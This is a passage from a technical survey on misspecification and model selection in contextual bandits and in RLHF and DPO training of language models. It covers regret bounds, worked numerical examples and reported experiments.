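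Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo (2020), in *Open Problem*, asked whether a learner given a list of policy sets, each containing the previous one, can do as well as if it had known the right set in advance. They wanted regret of order √(KT log N_m) against every set m at once, where N_m is the number of policies in set m. This would be possible with almost no extra regret if the learner could see the rewards of all actions after each round. They offered $300 for a solution to this problem or a related one.

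Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, proved that it is impossible with bandit feedback. With M sets, a learner can choose any number C in advance and have regret against every set m of order

max( C, ln N_m / C ) · √(MKT)

up to logarithms, but it can't do substantially better. Suppose ln N is 4 for a small set and 100 for a large one. A learner that knew the right set would have regret of about 2√(KT) or 10√(KT). Ignoring the factor √M, C = 2 gives 2√(KT) for the small set but 50√(KT) for the large one, and C = 10 gives 10√(KT) for both. When contexts and rewards are independent draws, the lower bound covers only algorithms that choose a policy before looking at the current context, as Exp4 does.

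Choosing among reward model classes is easier if one of them contains f*, because the learner can then detect a class that is too simple by its poor predictions of held-out rewards. The learner has no such test for a policy set that is too small, because it doesn't know how much reward the optimal policy would get.

Krishnamurthy and Athey solved this version of the problem for runs longer than about d³ rounds (a million when d = 100), where d is the complexity of the simplest correct class. Their algorithm, Mod-IGW, doesn't settle on one class from the start, because simple classes give better predictions while data are scarce. It can therefore have lower regret in early rounds than an algorithm that uses the correct class throughout.

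## Does the problem arise when language models are trained on a learned reward?

Developers often train a language model to produce responses that a learned reward model scores highly. Theorists analyse this as a contextual bandit in which the prompt is the context, the whole response is the action, and a penalty keeps the policy near a reference policy. In theory, misspecification of either the reward model or the language model can lower the true reward. Experiments with language models are consistent with this, but few isolate misspecification as the cause.

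### The penalised objective

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. They then train the language model to maximise

J(π) = average reward of π − (1/η) × KL(π, π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is usually the language model before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero if the policies are the same and grows as they become more different. A small η means a strong penalty.

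If any policy is allowed, the best one multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(η × reward) and rescales:

π(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) · exp(η f*(x, a)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. When the reference policy is uniform, this is the softmax rule with temperature 1/η.

Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the reward model overrates one of them by 0.1. With η = 10, training multiplies that response's odds by e, so the probabilities move from 0.5 each to about 0.73 and 0.27. The average true reward doesn't change, but the penalty lowers J by 0.011. Halving the error to 0.05 reduces the decrease in J to 0.003, about a quarter of its previous size.

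Optimizing a reward model that is within ε of the true reward everywhere gives a policy whose J is at most ηε²/2 below the optimum. Without a penalty, the loss can be as large as 2ε. With the penalty, the loss depends on the squared error, which under realizability is of order 1/t after t rounds. Summed over T rounds, the regret can therefore be of order log T instead of √T.

### How the penalty limits a bad update

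The penalty also stops the policy from dropping responses that the reference policy would give, which limits how far a model update can shift the data. In the step-function example, we can apply the penalised rule to the good fit, 1.5x − 0.25, with a reference policy that chooses both actions equally often. With η = 2, the next fitted line for action 1 crosses 0.5 at x = 0.498, very close to the correct point, x = 0.5. With η = 10, it crosses at x = 0.34, and with η = 100, it lies above 0.5 everywhere.

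Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, use the same limit to prove a regret bound for a learner with no exploration bonus. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can be more than e^(2η) times as likely under one penalised policy as under another. Data from old policies therefore remain useful for new ones, and regret is at most of order

η e^(2η) · log T · log(|F|T/δ)

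The factor e^(2η) is about 7.4 for η = 1 and about 485 million for η = 10, so the guarantee is useful only when the penalty is strong. The theorem also assumes realizability, whether the learner observes rewards or only which of two responses someone prefers.

### Regret when the reward class is wrong

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also assumes realizability. Its learner adds a confidence bonus to each predicted reward, and the proof requires the sum to be at least the true reward. As with LinUCB, the sum can fall below the true reward when the class doesn't contain f*.

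Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop this assumption. They compare the learner with the best penalised policy for the true reward f*, whether or not f* is in the class. Their measure of misspecification is the uniform error ε, taken over all prompts and responses. In each round, their algorithm, MR-KL-UCB,

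1. fits a reward model f̂ by least squares to all past data;
2. gives each response a bonus of βu + ε, capped at 1, where u measures how much models that agree on past data can still disagree about this response;
3. adds the bonus to the predicted reward and limits the sum to between 0 and 1;
4. draws a response with probability proportional to π_ref × exp(η × this sum).

The multiplier β is of order √log(|F|T/δ). The added ε allows for misspecification, as the extra term does in the enlarged LinUCB bonus.

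Their theorem states that regret in J is at most of order

η [ D log(|F|T/δ) + ε²T ]

where D is the eluder dimension of the model class. With ε = 0, the bound reduces to the earlier one for realizable rewards. For tasks of H steps, they prove a similar result with a misspecification term of order ηH³ε²T.

However, the misspecification term in the bandit theorem is too small. Least squares can return a model whose total squared distance from the best model, over past data, is of order ε²T. The proof includes this error in the bonus but omits it when summing the squared bonuses. Correcting the sum multiplies the term by about D, which gives ηDε²T.

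The hidden-action example of Lattimore and colleagues shows that the stated bound can't hold in general. Suppose there are 10³⁰ possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy, and one has reward 1 while the rest have reward 0. With about 5.5 million features, a linear model can have a uniform error of ε = 0.01. For η = 138, the stated misspecification term is then 0.014 per round, up to a constant. But the learner loses about 0.5 per round until it finds the good response, which in the worst case takes about 5 × 10²⁹ rounds. Making ε smaller and adding features can make the mismatch arbitrarily large.

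For linear rewards with d features, D is d up to logarithmic factors, so the corrected loss per round is of order η(ε√d)². This is η times the square of the usual loss from misspecification in linear bandits. With η = 10, d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the corrected loss is 0.1 per round, ignoring constants.

The learner must know ε to set the bonus. Hong and colleagues suggest using a master algorithm when ε is unknown, but they don't calculate how much this adds to regret. The uniform error is also a strict measure for language because it covers every possible response to every prompt. The algorithm observes rewards directly, whereas people in RLHF usually compare responses. The algorithm also needs a routine that computes u, and the paper reports no experiments.

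### A reward model fitted only once

Developers commonly fit the reward model once, to comparisons of responses from the reference policy, and then train the language model for many steps. During this training, the policy moves towards responses that were rare in the comparison data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that when the true reward is outside the reward model's class, the model that best fits the old responses is generally not the best fit for the new ones. The policy may therefore not converge to the best policy, even with unlimited comparisons and training.

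Their remedy is to refit the reward model to the same comparisons, with each pair weighted by

[ π(a) π(b) ] / [ π_ref(a) π_ref(b) ]

where a and b are the two responses and π is the current policy. They prove that, with enough data, the refitted model predicts preferences between the current policy's responses as well as any model in the class. The error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight, which can be enormous for long responses. As they acknowledge, the result also doesn't guarantee that training reaches the best policy.

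### Direct preference optimisation as a misspecified fit

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best penalised policy and reverses it, so that every policy π has an implied reward:

r_π(x, a) = (1/η) log( π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) )

Both DPO and the usual reward models assume that people prefer a to b with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(f*(x, a) − f*(x, b)))). DPO chooses the policy whose implied reward best explains the observed preferences. The implied reward omits a constant for each prompt, but this constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. If the policy class contains every possible policy, DPO gives the same result as RLHF with an accurate reward model.

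A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses, so its implied rewards cover only a small part of all reward functions. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO picks the implied reward closest to f*, weighting each pair of responses by how often it was compared. A different mix of data can therefore give a different policy even with unlimited data, as with least squares in a bandit.

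Their example has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so all three responses are equally likely and the average reward is 2. The table gives DPO's result for η = 0.1 with unlimited data.

| Comparisons in the data | θ | Probability of B, the best response | Average reward |
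|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all between A and C | 0.100 | 0.301 | 1.97 |
| Equal numbers of all three pairs | −0.043 | 0.348 | 2.01 |
| Almost all between A and B | −0.050 | 0.350 | 2.02 |

People prefer A to C, and DPO can match this only by raising θ, which also makes B less likely. If the other two pairs are equally common, training lowers the average reward when more than about 65% of comparisons are between A and C. RLHF with an accurate reward model would set θ to about −0.05 whatever the mix of comparisons. The reference policy gives every response a probability of 1/3 and the fit is exact, so the failure doesn't come from missing data or poor optimisation.

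### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each response in the data. These numbers let AuxDPO fit preferences that the policy class can't represent. To a first approximation, adding them to the true reward must leave the best policy in the class unchanged. This constraint keeps them from absorbing the information needed to improve the policy.

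In the example, the constraint requires the numbers for A and B to be equal, so only θ can account for people's preference for B over A. The number for C is free, so comparisons with C no longer shift θ in the wrong direction. As long as the data include all three pairs, AuxDPO sets θ to −0.05 no matter how often each pair appears.

The theorem shows that AuxDPO comes as close as desired to the RLHF policy when the penalty is strong enough. It relies on a linear approximation around the reference policy, so it doesn't cover training that moves the policy far from that reference. Enforcing the constraint exactly takes too much computation for large language models, so Gopalan and colleagues instead penalize violations of it within each batch of data.

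### Whether the reward class or the policy class is wrong

RLHF can fail because its reward model is too simple, a problem that DPO avoids by not using one. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods with unlimited data and exact optimisation:

| | Policy class contains the best policy | Policy class doesn't contain it |
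|---|---|---|
| Reward class contains f* | Equal | RLHF is at least as good |
| Reward class doesn't contain f* | DPO is at least as good | Either can be better |

If the reward and policy classes are both wrong but represent the same reward functions, RLHF and DPO give equally good policies. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons from the current policy, can then do better than both. But Shi and colleagues give an example where only the policy class is wrong and online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO.

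They also argue that a language model is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished response, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it must account for the rewards of everything that could follow each token. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier results that, even for some simple checks on finished text, no such model can match the target distribution, which is the original model's distribution restricted to text that passes.

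*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related problem with its own training methods. If the policy class doesn't contain the best policy, the policy in the class that best fits the preferences may be far from the one closest to the best policy. The paper's theorems don't cover this case.

### Measurements in language models

Shi and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a direct test, because they controlled which class was restricted. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. To restrict the policy class, they froze the first half of the network's blocks. To restrict the reward class, they trained only the last block and the output layer of the reward model. RLHF did better than online DPO when they restricted only the policy and worse when they restricted only the reward model, as the theory predicts.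 It also did worse when they restricted both. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

Ackermann and colleagues tested their reweighted reward model on summaries of online posts and on short chatbot replies. They used a larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, in place of human judges. The table gives the share of responses that this larger model scored higher than a reference answer, with the reweighted model refitted twice during training.

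| Language model and task | Standard RLHF | With refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Much of this gain may be unrelated to misspecification. At each refit, the method also replaces the reference policy in the penalty with the current policy. In a test with one random seed, standard RLHF scored 59.6%. Changing only the reference policy raised this to 67.5%, adding one refit raised it to 68.6%, and a second refit raised it to 71.7%. The weights were also very weak, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to reduce variance. A pair that is a million times as likely under the new policy as under the old one then counts only about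 1.4% more.

Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO on two Llama models and one Qwen model. AuxDPO improved accuracy more than DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. The differences were largest when the training data came from a different source than the test. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro correctly before training. After training on general preference data, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. On law questions, DPO lowered its score from 27.3% to 23.6%.

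AuxDPO also did better when only a small part of the network could change, where misspecification should be most severe. But the experiments measured benchmark accuracy rather than the reward in the theorem, and the true reward behind the preference data is unknown, so the results don't show how much of DPO's shortfall comes from misspecification. The comparison also leaves out two-stage RLHF, the method whose policy AuxDPO is designed to reach.
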